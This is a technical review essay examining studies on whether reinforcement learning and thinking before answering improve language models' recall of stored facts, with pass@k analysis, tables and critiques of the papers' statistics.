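An answer that appears in none of the samples may still have a small probability, as with the tuned Gemma 3, and Yang and colleagues think that some of these facts are in the weights but strongly suppressed. Some repairs may also be better guesses, because a question about a nationality or a decade has few plausible answers. Repair rates count only gains. Measuring the net effect would require subtracting the questions that went from right to wrong, as Harmon and colleagues do for other kinds of training.

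The pass@k curves show the same shift. On Natural Questions, the trained models do as well with one or two samples as the original models do with 16 or 32, but by k = 256 the gap has narrowed greatly. Suppose training raises the chance of sampling a correct answer from 2% to 50%. The chance of getting it at least once in 16 samples then rises from 28% to almost 100%, but in 256 samples it was already above 99% before training. If training makes answers the model could already produce more likely, we would expect this pattern of curves that are far apart at small k and close at large k.

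However, a model that knew only that an event happened in one of 50 years would also have a 2% chance of guessing the right year, so it would also pass at k = 256. The convergence therefore can't show that the original model had stored the fact. The accuracy of single answers on unseen questions is better evidence, because a model that was only guessing would have no way to learn which of the 50 years was right.

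The repairs also show that training did more than raise the probability of answers that were already the most likely. Lowering the temperature does that, and it leaves the most likely answer in place even if it is wrong. Greedy decoding had given a wrong answer to every repaired question. On questions outside the training set, a right answer that had appeared in about a tenth of the samples before training often became the most likely answer afterwards. The weights probably held some information about which answer was right that the original probabilities did not reflect. The models may also have learned what kind of answer a question set expects, such as a full date instead of a year. But supervised fine-tuning should teach that as well, and it never gained more than 3 points on Natural Questions.

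### Which training questions help

Yang and colleagues also sorted the training questions by accessibility. "Inaccessible" questions had no correct answer in 128 samples, "partially accessible" ones had 3 to 64, and "highly accessible" ones had 65 or more. They left out questions with one or two correct samples as too noisy. They trained a separate model on an equal number of questions from each group, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and measured how much of the full gain each one achieved:

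recovery = (accuracy with the subset − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all the data − accuracy before)

Inaccessible questions make up about 18% of the training data, and training on them alone recovered 83% of the gain on average. Training on only the partially accessible questions recovered 70%, and training on only the highly accessible ones recovered 31%. These figures come from separate training runs and add up to 184%, so they can't be shares of one total. Yang and colleagues' statement that the hardest examples "drive" about 83% of the gain therefore doesn't mean that the other examples contribute only 17%. The model evidently learns much the same thing in each run. Training on inaccessible and partially accessible questions together recovered the whole gain.

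The poor result for highly accessible questions follows from the table of advantages, since the model learns nothing from a group of five right answers. It is harder to explain why training on inaccessible questions worked. If an answer has a probability of 0.5%, a group of five contains it about 2.5% of the time. Training makes eight passes through the data, so each question gets 40 attempts and an 18% chance of at least one right answer. These rare right answers seem to be enough to start the learning. The average reward on the inaccessible questions began near zero and rose steadily during training.

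This makes the failure on SimpleQA more puzzling. Small models may never have stored many of its facts, or may have stored them too weakly for this training to bring out. That is more likely than the explanation Yang and colleagues give, which is that rewards were too sparse because the models initially get only about 4% to 5% of SimpleQA right. Rewards were even sparser at first on the inaccessible questions from the other sets, and there were at most about 1,800 of those, close to SimpleQA's 2,000. Training on other sets, where rewards were plentiful, didn't help on SimpleQA either.

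Every question in these experiments requires recalling a single fact. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the trained models could answer reversed questions or chain two facts through a bridge entity, though others have since applied reinforcement learning without thinking to taught facts. A test of these abilities would have to account for the trained models' better recall, which would raise two-hop accuracy by itself.

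The starting models had also already been instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning improves recall beyond the base model's or restores recall that instruction tuning had weakened.

### The wider dispute

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes answers they could already produce more likely, which many call sharpening. The argument has mostly concerned mathematics and code, where models write out their reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original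 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts fell. A distilled model, by contrast, stayed above its base model at every number of attempts, having learned new patterns from a stronger teacher.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for sharpening. Much post-training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For a single question, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β the weight of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a right answer's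 probability is multiplied by about 7.4 before rescaling, so it rises from 10% to 45%, or from 0.1% to 0.7%. An answer with zero probability stays at zero. Yang and colleagues used a far weaker penalty, so sampling probably limited their experiment more than the penalty did, since a model can learn only from right answers it produces.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts a correct final answer even when the reasoning is faulty. They counted an attempt as correct only if a second model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

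They also explain why a reward for final answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of attempts reason correctly, and correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time. Over a large group, the average advantage is then about +0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading some of the reasoning. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their original model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. The sample is small and the material easy, and lucky answers may be more common on harder problems. When a model answers at once, there is no reasoning to check, so a lucky guess is even harder to tell from recall.

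Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found both effects in small models whose training data they controlled completely. They pre-trained the models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems of the length seen in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 on longer problems, even though an attempt counted only if its steps were also correct. The models had learned the individual operations in pre-training, and reinforcement learning taught them to combine more of them. Recalling one fact doesn't require combining operations, so the result of Yang and colleagues resembles the result on problems of the length seen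 in pre-training.

Evidence from agents, models that use tools over many steps, is also mixed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the lead of models trained on tool use over their base model grew with k, but only on tasks that require gathering information in sequence. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their released post-trained versions on three agent benchmarks. With up to 128 attempts, the base models often overtook the post-trained ones.

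On WebShop, an online shopping test, post-training raised the share of tasks that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 always solved from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share the model never solved in 128 attempts from 12.4% to 44%. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a special prompt and more forgiving tool parsing, but not the post-trained models, which did worse with them. The post-trained models had been through a mixture of supervised, preference and reinforcement training that their developers haven't fully disclosed, so the losses can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

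## Reasoning models against their instruction-tuned versions

Yang and colleagues rewarded models for recalling facts, but most reasoning models get their reinforcement learning mainly from mathematics and code. Zhang and colleagues report that even this training helps models recall facts such as what a patent code stands for. They compared eight reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts on questions about stored facts, and the reasoning models led by up to 27 points when the prompt asked for a bare answer. In their view, reinforcement learning gives a model no new facts but teaches it to search its memory step by step, which they call traversal. Their figures also fit the simpler explanation that the reasoning models did better because they could think before answering, while the instruction-tuned ones answered at once. Most of the lead disappears when both kinds of model write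 before answering.

### Pairs, tests and prompts

One pair is DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The others come from DeepSeek-V3.1, two generations of Moonshot AI's Kimi models and four Qwen models, and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Zhang and colleagues label the members of each pair "instruct" and "reasoning". They also use "RL" interchangeably with "reasoning", although they acknowledge that most of these models went through several kinds of training.

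PopQA supplied 5,000 questions with short written answers, one of which asks for the capital of Poni Province in Burkina Faso (Gaoua). MedConceptsQA gives the code for a diagnosis, procedure or drug and asks which of four descriptions fits it. The team wrote a third test, IPC-Lookup, with 94 questions of the same form about codes in the International Patent Classification. Random guessing scores 25% on both MedConceptsQA and IPC-Lookup.

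Each model answered every question under three prompts. The direct prompt requests only the final answer. Under the structured prompt, the model has to recall a code's general category and how the code breaks down, assess each option, and then choose. PopQA has no hierarchy, so its structured prompt has the model name the type of fact, recall related facts, and answer.

The team calls the remaining prompt chain-of-thought, but its template puts the answer before the explanation, so an instruct model that follows it answers before writing any reasoning. The structured prompt is therefore the only one of the three that reliably makes an instruct model write out its reasoning before answering.

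### The code 57.95

A question from MedConceptsQA illustrates how writing before answering can help. It asks what procedure code 57.95 stands for in ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases that groups procedure codes by body system. The options are relieving pressure in the eye, replacing an indwelling urinary catheter, fusing a joint and taking a biopsy of the heart.

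Under the direct prompt, DeepSeek-V3 chose the eye procedure. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, it made the same mistake, then justified it with an explanation about glaucoma. Under the structured prompt, it wrote that category 57 covers operations on the bladder and that 57.95 is the replacement of a catheter, and chose correctly.

R1 answered correctly under the direct prompt, but it reasoned first. It recalled that codes 55 to 59 cover the urinary system and category 57 the bladder, chose the catheter as the answer, and ruled out the other options one by one.

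V3 evidently had the fact about category 57 in its weights but did not use it when it answered immediately. To do so, it would have had to get from 57 to the bladder, and from the bladder to the matching option, in a single pass. Balesni and colleagues describe this difficulty for two-hop questions, and writing "bladder" before answering removes it.

V3 could have answered this example without having stored the description of 57.95 itself. Only one option concerns the bladder, so a model that knows the category can find the answer by elimination, and V3 could have copied the words about the catheter from the options. Other questions are harder to answer this way. For code 66.97, all four options concern the female reproductive organs, and the wrong options in the patent questions come from entries with the same parent or grandparent as the right one.

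### How much of the gap is thinking

The appendix confirms that other reasoning models behaved like R1 under the direct prompt, keeping their final replies short but still reasoning beforehand. The direct comparison is therefore between an instruct model's immediate answers and a reasoning model's answers after thinking, and it gives no score for the immediate answers of a model such as R1.

Some pairs are probably one set of weights with thinking switched on or off. The examples in the appendix label the members of the Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B pairs "Think" and "NonThink", and the team also refers to a "DeepSeek-V3.1-NonThink". Qwen3-8B is from the same generation as Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it probably works the same way. The other four pairs appear to be separately trained checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on MedConceptsQA in percent and the reasoning model's lead in percentage points.

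| Pair | Weights | Instruct, direct | Reasoning, direct | Lead, direct | Lead, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | separate | 37.9 | 48.2 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | separate | 54.2 | 64.1 | 9.9 | −5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | separate | 54.1 | 77.8 | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | separate | 59.5 | 83.4 | 23.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | probably shared | 33.8 | 40.0 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | shared | 39.8 | 49.8 | 10.0 | −1.3 |
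| DeepSeek-V3.1 | shared | 52.6 | 79.4 | 26.8 | −1.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | shared | 69.9 | 90.5 | 20.6 | 3.6 |

Under the direct prompt, reasoning models lead their instruction-tuned versions by an average of 17 points in the separately trained pairs and 16 points in the pairs that seem to share weights. A difference in training can't explain the lead when both versions use the same weights, so thinking alone is enough to produce a gap of this size. The direct-prompt results therefore give little reason to attribute the lead to the rest of the reasoning model's training.

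When a reasoning model and its "instruct" version share the same weights, the instruct version has already had reasoning training. Only comparisons between separately trained versions can show an effect of that training, and they mix it with the effect of the reasoning model thinking before it answers.

The structured prompt removes most of the difference in thinking and shrinks the reasoning models' lead on all three tests. The next table gives that lead in points, averaged across the eight pairs.

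| Test | Direct | Answer, then explanation | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 6.7 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| MedConceptsQA | 16.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Patent codes | 7.9 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

These averages come from the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues list, because a few of their other figures don't match those accuracies. For example, their text gives a gap of 12.7 points for Kimi-K2.5 on PopQA under the direct prompt, but that is the gap under the chain-of-thought prompt. The listed accuracies under the direct prompt are 50.7% and 59.7%, a gap of 9.0 points.

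Zhang and colleagues interpret the effect of the structured prompt as evidence that instruct models hold the facts but lack a method for recalling them. Their results are good evidence that the facts are stored. Kimi-K2.5 without thinking got 29% of the medical questions wrong on all three attempts under the direct prompt and 6% under the structured prompt, while the share it got right every time rose from 60% to 78%. No prompt could produce this improvement if the weights did not contain the facts in some form, though ruling out wrong answers probably helped as well.

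The evidence that the model has to work through a hierarchy is weaker. Unlike the chain-of-thought prompt, the structured prompt names the steps and puts them before the answer. A prompt that let the model reason first without naming the steps would have separated these two differences. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking also helps with simple factual questions, which have no hierarchy to work through.

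The reasoning models also had not fully learned to search the knowledge in their weights. On PopQA, seven of the eight improved with the chain-of-thought prompt, with R1 rising from 51.3% to 55.7% and Kimi-K2.5 from 59.7% to 70.0%. Some of this gain may come from the format of the replies, since instruct models improved too, even though their explanations came after their answers and so couldn't have improved them. But Ma and Hewitt found a similar, small effect when they told GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, to think step by step. Its recall rose by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, while the same prompt did not help on mathematics.

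The reasoning models' lead when both models in a pair write before answering is the best estimate in these data of what reasoning training adds to recall with thinking. In the four separately trained pairs, this lead averages 3.5 points on MedConceptsQA and 4.4 on PopQA. The individual leads range from −5.1 to 8.6 points and also reflect every other difference between the checkpoints. The 94 patent-code questions are too few to detect an effect this small, because the gap between two models that each score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

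DeepSeek-V3 and the later DeepSeek-V3.1 allow a rough comparison of immediate answers. V3 had no long-reasoning training, while V3.1 can think before answering. Under the direct prompt, V3 scored 54.1% on MedConceptsQA, and V3.1 without thinking scored 52.6%. On PopQA they scored 43.0% and 42.9%. If reasoning training had improved V3.1's recall without thinking, its scores should have been higher than V3's.

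Kimi's generations differ more. The instruct version of Kimi-K2 scored 59.5% on the medical codes and Kimi-K2.5 without thinking scored 69.9%, but PopQA scores did not change. The developers also changed other things between generations, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training. Together, the comparisons give no consistent sign that reasoning training improves immediate answers.

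The DeepSeek-V3.1 row of the data looks wrong. The model's PopQA scores with and without thinking are almost identical under all three prompts (42.9% and 42.9% direct, 50.8% and 50.6% with an explanation, 56.7% and 56.5% structured), and its patent scores are within about two points of each other, but on the medical codes thinking added 26.8 points under the direct prompt. A likely explanation is that thinking was not switched on in the PopQA and patent runs. If so, the averages above slightly understate what thinking adds.

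### Longer paths

If reasoning training teaches traversal, its advantage should grow with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues built two tests of this, in which a model must find the nearest common ancestor of two entries in a hierarchy. For the patent codes A47L 5/24 and A47L 5/30, the paths upward are:

A47L 5/24 → A47L 5/22

A47L 5/30 → A47L 5/28 → A47L 5/22

The answer is A47L 5/22, and the depth of the question is three, the total number of steps on both paths. The model has to recall the entries to find a code's parent, because the classification marks levels by indentation in its printed list and not in the numbers.

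Besides the final answer, the team scored the path itself:

PathMatch = (F1 + CSS) / 2

F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of predicted ancestors that are correct and R is the share of true ancestors that the model named. CSS measures order as the length of the longest sequence of ancestors that appears in the same order in both paths, divided by the number of true ancestors. If a model goes from 5/30 to 5/22 and skips 5/28, then for that path alone P is 1, R is 0.5, F1 is 0.67, CSS is 0.5, and PathMatch is 0.58.

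DeepSeek-V3 did better on short paths, with a PathMatch of 0.865 against R1's 0.725 at depth 2. R1 led from depth 4 onward, with a lead of 0.107 at depth 6. Final-answer scores also crossed over, but the gap did not widen steadily.

Each depth has only 20 questions. If single-question scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two 20-question averages has a standard error of about 0.095. Neither R1's lead at depth 6 nor V3's lead at depth 2 would then be clearly distinguishable from chance, although a consistent change with depth is stronger evidence than either lead alone.

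Zhang and colleagues report a similar crossover on the other test, which is larger. It has 100 questions at each depth from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. These questions are easier to answer from general knowledge. For example, a model can guess that the common ancestor of SoftballLeague and MixedMartialArtsLeague is SportsLeague without having memorised the hierarchy.

PathMatch requires a model to write out its path, so V3 was not answering immediately in the depth tests. These tests are therefore a fairer comparison of what reasoning training adds to written search than the direct prompt is. R1 did worse than V3 on short paths, which counts against a general improvement in recall, because that should help at every depth. A gain only on long paths suggests that R1 is better at keeping a long chain of recalled steps in order.

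### The distilled model

Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, a reasoning model, and the distilled model that DeepSeek trained on R1's written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version | MedConceptsQA, direct | MedConceptsQA, structured | PopQA, direct | PopQA, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1 | 40.4 | 28.1 | 29.9 |
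| Distilled | 37.5 | 44.7 | 33.2 | 32.8 |
| Instruct | 37.9 | 46.9 | 30.2 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning | 48.2 | 50.5 | 38.6 | 37.5 |

The base model's direct score on MedConceptsQA is below chance. Its score rose to 40.4% under the structured prompt, so the low direct score probably reflects the lack of worked examples more than a lack of knowledge.

The distilled model scores lower than the reasoning model on both tests. Compared with the instruct model, it is level on the medical codes under the direct prompt and 2 points lower under the structured one, but 2 to 4 points higher on PopQA under all three prompts. PopQA is the purer test of recall because it offers no options to choose from. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the distilled model is worse at recall than the reasoning model, but not that it is worse than the instruct model.

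The size of the reasoning model's lead on PopQA depends on which score for the instruct model is right. In the comparison of eight pairs, the same instruct model with the same direct prompt scores 25.2% instead of 30.2%. With 5,000 questions, chance can't explain a 5-point difference. If 30.2% is correct, the reasoning model leads by 8.4 points with direct prompting, not the 13.4 that Zhang and colleagues highlight.

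To find out why the distilled model falls short, the team read 40 of its wrong answers to structured prompts. In 80% of them, the model used self-correcting phrases such as "wait" but kept its first guess. For code 00.09, for example, it assigned the code to therapeutic ultrasound, double-checked the description, repeated the same description and chose its answer to match. In the other 20%, it switched between several options and settled on a wrong one.

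Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the model the wording of self-correction but not the trial and error that reinforcement learning rewards. This is plausible, but their sample contains only failures. They also compare the model with R1, which has 671 billion parameters and has probably stored far more codes than a 32-billion-parameter model. A model that lacks a fact will fail even if it does reconsider its answer. The wrong answers of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would have been a better control.

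### Changes inside the network

If later training improved the search for facts and left the facts alone, it should change how the network processes a question more than how it processes a statement. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 procedure codes. They gave each version of Qwen2.5-32B a question, such as what medical code 87.15 describes, and separately the full statement that 87.15 is a contrast radiogram of the sinus. At every layer they took the activations at the final token, which form a long list of numbers, and compared them with those of the base model by cosine similarity:

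cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, so later training has changed little except perhaps their scale. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Version | Questions | Statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.010 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.011 |
| Distilled | 0.808 | 0.892 | 0.084 |

Representations of questions changed more than representations of statements in every version. In the first version of their paper, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah (2025) interpreted this as a sign that reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model traverses its knowledge. The revised abstract attributes the change to "reasoning" instead.

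Neither wording fits the numbers well. The difference between questions and statements is almost the same in the reasoning model as in the instruct model, so it can't explain the reasoning model's better recall. The difference is by far the largest in the distilled model, which recalls less than the reasoning model. A large change in how a model processes questions evidently doesn't indicate how well it answers them.

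A statement about code 87.15 already contains the code's description, so its activations show how the network processes a fact it has just read, not whether the fact is still in the weights. A tuned model has also learned to begin a reply at the end of a question, while a base model has not, so any training in answering questions would probably shift the activations there, even if recall stayed the same.

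### Training on unseen facts

Because released pairs differ in many ways, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model themselves, starting from Qwen3-8B. They looked for PopQA questions about facts that were probably absent from the model's pre-training data and facts that probably appeared there often. To estimate this, they counted how often the subject and the answer appear within 100 tokens of each other in Dolma, an open collection of pre-training text. They classed facts with a count of zero as unseen and those with a count above 100 as frequent. They acknowledge that the counts are only a proxy, because Qwen's own pre-training data are private.

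They kept only the questions from both groups that Qwen3-8B got wrong in three separate runs. They also made sure the two groups shared no type of relation, so if one had questions about birthplaces, the other did not. This left 731 questions about unseen facts for training and 208 about frequent facts for testing.

One copy of the model was trained with GRPO, which rewarded any response that contained an acceptable answer, and another by supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. The GRPO copy then answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, and the supervised copy answered 0.96% correctly.

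Those percentages correspond to 21 and 2 questions out of 208. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, the type the team uses, runs from about 7% to 15% for reinforcement learning and from about 0.3% to 3.4% for supervised training, so the advantage of reinforcement learning is unlikely to be due to chance. The training questions covered different facts and relations, so the model can't have learned the test answers from them.

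The starting score of 0% is less informative, because the team selected test questions that the untrained model had missed three times. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly misses it three times in a row 73% of the time, so the untrained model would probably have got a few of the 208 right on a fourth attempt. The supervised copy got two right, which suggests that this effect is small, unless supervised training on obscure facts made recall worse.

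The reward could also inflate the gain. A response that names several candidates earns full marks if one of them is right, so a model can raise its reward by listing more guesses. If the team graded the test the same way, some of the 21 correct answers may come from longer lists.

To find out why reinforcement learning worked, Zhang and colleagues then compared versions of GRPO and rejection fine-tuning that drew new answers from the current model more or less often. More frequent sampling gave better results. Rejection fine-tuning with repeated sampling did about as well as GRPO with continuous sampling, although it trains only on correct answers and never penalises wrong ones.

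Infrequent sampling may therefore explain much of the deficit of rejection fine-tuning in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

It is unclear whether the 10 points are a gain in immediate answers, because the paper does not specify whether Qwen3-8B could think during training and testing. The limit of 10,000 tokens per response leaves room for thinking, but the team calls the starting model "Instruct", which elsewhere is its label for Qwen3 models with thinking off. If thinking was off, the result would be a small-scale counterpart of what Yang and colleagues found. Otherwise, the model may only have learned to write longer or better searches before answering.

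The experiment rewarded the model for recalling facts, so it shows that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve access to other facts. It doesn't test whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does the same. If Qwen3-8B can switch thinking on and off, it had also been through reasoning training before the experiment.

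## How written reasoning retrieves a single fact

Models answer questions about a single fact better when they think first, even a question like the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The reason is less obvious than for a patent code or a two-hop question, where thinking plausibly helps because there are intermediate steps to write down. Here there is nothing to deduce, and the model only has to find the year in its weights. *Thinking to Recall* shows that some of the benefit remains even when the written text is meaningless.

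### The same weights with thinking on and off

Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, three hybrid models in which a setting turns thinking on or off. Both settings use the same weights, so the comparison measures only what thinking adds.

The team asked 2,000 questions. Half came from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA. The other half came from EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from templates. The team kept four templates, which ask who makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and whom a person married. All four have so many possible answers that guessing rarely works. The team drew up to 100 answers per question and estimated pass@k from the number of right ones, c, among n samples:

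pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen samples include no right answer. If one of 100 samples is right, pass@10 is 10%.

In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. Without thinking, the models did not catch up within 100 attempts, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out answers that are effectively unreachable without it. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues and Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the original models caught up or nearly did once they had enough attempts.

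As with the tuned Gemma 3, though, an answer missing from the samples may be very unlikely rather than impossible, and the curves might still meet at a larger k. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) rules out more varied guesses as the main reason thinking raises pass@k in models that think by default. In its tests, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models had encoded but could not state directly, but only 5–15% of the facts they had not encoded.

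The largest gain is the least certain, because the sampling settings differed between the two modes. Qwen's pass@k on SimpleQA Verified nearly doubled with thinking, but the team followed the developer's recommended settings. With thinking on, Qwen sampled from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, compared with 80% with thinking off. The stricter cut-off rules out unlikely answers, which are the ones that raise pass@k at large k. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same settings in both modes, so its gain is clearer evidence that thinking helps.

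The difference in settings also weakens a broader claim, that less capable models benefit more from thinking. The team summarised each pair of curves in one number:

Ω = Σ k × (on_k − off_k)/off_k ÷ Σ k

Here on_k and off_k are pass@k with thinking on and off, and k runs from 1 to 100. Values of k above 70 carry half the weight. Because Ω measures relative gains, a rise from 10% to 20% counts five times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, so a weak model can have a high Ω without gaining more percentage points than a stronger one.

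Ω is more useful for checking whether thinking helps by breaking questions into parts. SimpleQA Verified labels 903 of its 1,000 questions as needing a single step. The questions labelled as complex did not gain more from thinking than the single-step ones, which suggests that decomposition is not the main benefit, but there are few complex questions and the uncertainty is wide.

### Tokens without content

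To test whether the number of thinking tokens matters apart from their meaning, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. The table gives its accuracy on a single attempt.

| | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated "Let me think." | 26.2% | 55.4% |
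| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row comes from a separate analysis that left out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second. Even if the model would have answered every omitted question correctly, the meaningless text accounts for at least three fifths of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA Verified and three quarters on EntityQuestions. The paper attributes most of the benefit of thinking to the facts it contains, but bases this on pass@k at many values of k. For a single attempt, extra tokens seem to account for most of the gain.

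A model might do better in thinking mode only because its training favoured that mode. To test this, the team also tried a single "Let me think.", which turns on thinking mode but adds hardly any tokens. Repeating the phrase gave consistently better results, so length itself matters. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved until the dummy text reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

In one of the team's examples, about Pennington's induction year, Flash answered 2019 without thinking. With thinking, it correctly answered 2018, although its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. Flash also answered 2018 with the repeated sentence, but it answered incorrectly with the single sentence. Because sampling is random, one example proves little.

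Gekhman and colleagues suggest that extra tokens let the model get around the depth limit of a single pass. That is true when the model writes out an intermediate result, such as the year in the Nobel question. But "Let me think." is the same text whatever the network has found, so it carries no result back to the first layer. A later position can read the internal states of earlier positions, but only from lower layers, so the extra positions let the network do more work in parallel without lengthening the chain of steps. It might process the question several times or look up several candidates.

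Measurements inside other models fit this account. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3 questions such as what Mozart's age at death plus 93 is. Adding dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, the team could read intermediate values from the model's internal states at the dots. These values formed in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, so the computation looked like an ordinary immediate answer spread over more positions.

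The choice of meaningless text still matters. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the best filler differs from model to model. It also cautions that extra computation may not explain the whole gain, because inserted tokens shift positions and attention too. In *Think Fast* (2026), counting sequences of up to 1,000 numbers had no overall effect across a set of benchmarks, though repeating the question helped some models a little. Filler may help a model only on the right kind of task, or only when it appears where the model normally thinks.

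### Facts that prime other facts

The thinking that Gekhman and colleagues examined consisted mostly of candidate answers, search plans and related facts, and rarely contained a derivation. They suspected that writing a related fact makes the answer easier to retrieve, as hearing one word helps a person recall a related one. They called this factual priming.

To test this, the researchers had a language model extract the facts from each passage of thinking. They removed facts that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or Flash's own answer. Then they gave the remaining facts back to Flash, either in place of its thinking or as extra text in the prompt with thinking off. For comparison, they gave Flash meaningless text of about the same length.

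The lists of facts did considerably better than the meaningless text in both arrangements. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a list worked as well as the full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

For example, Flash without thinking named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. After the filter deleted from this reasoning the statement that Birendra was the tenth, Flash with thinking off read the rest of the list and still named him. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

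A list of nine kings in order also makes it easy to continue to the tenth, and a single question can't show whether the model is continuing the sequence or using a looser association. The filter removes a statement only if it connects the answer to the question, so the answer can still appear in the list, and choosing among a few names is easier than producing one. When the team removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the lists helped less, but still more than the meaningless text did. Some of the benefit therefore comes from seeing the answer among the candidates, and some from facts that don't mention it.

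### When the written facts are false

The cues a model writes for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Flash attempt each question 100 times, and used a model with web search to check every factual claim Flash wrote while thinking. They excluded attempts with no factual claims or with any the checker could not judge true or false, and called an attempt clean if all its claims were true.

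| Share of final answers that were right | All facts true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could account for these gaps, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The team therefore compared attempts at the same question, separating those that contained a false fact from those that did not. For each question with at least ten attempts of each kind, they plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, and they interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts lower accuracy.

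But a slope below 1 can appear without any such effect. With ten clean attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 16 points, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. The average difference within questions would not have this bias. Even a real difference within questions might not be causal, since a false fact may only be a sign that the attempt had already gone wrong. Inserting false facts into clean thinking would test this directly. In the audit, false facts accompany wrong answers, and they plausibly cause some of them.

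The possible gain from avoiding false facts looks modest. In a simulation, choosing only attempts that contained facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring those facts to be true raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the corresponding figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. A system that can check every fact by web search could look up the answer instead, so the result is mainly useful as a guide to what training might reward.

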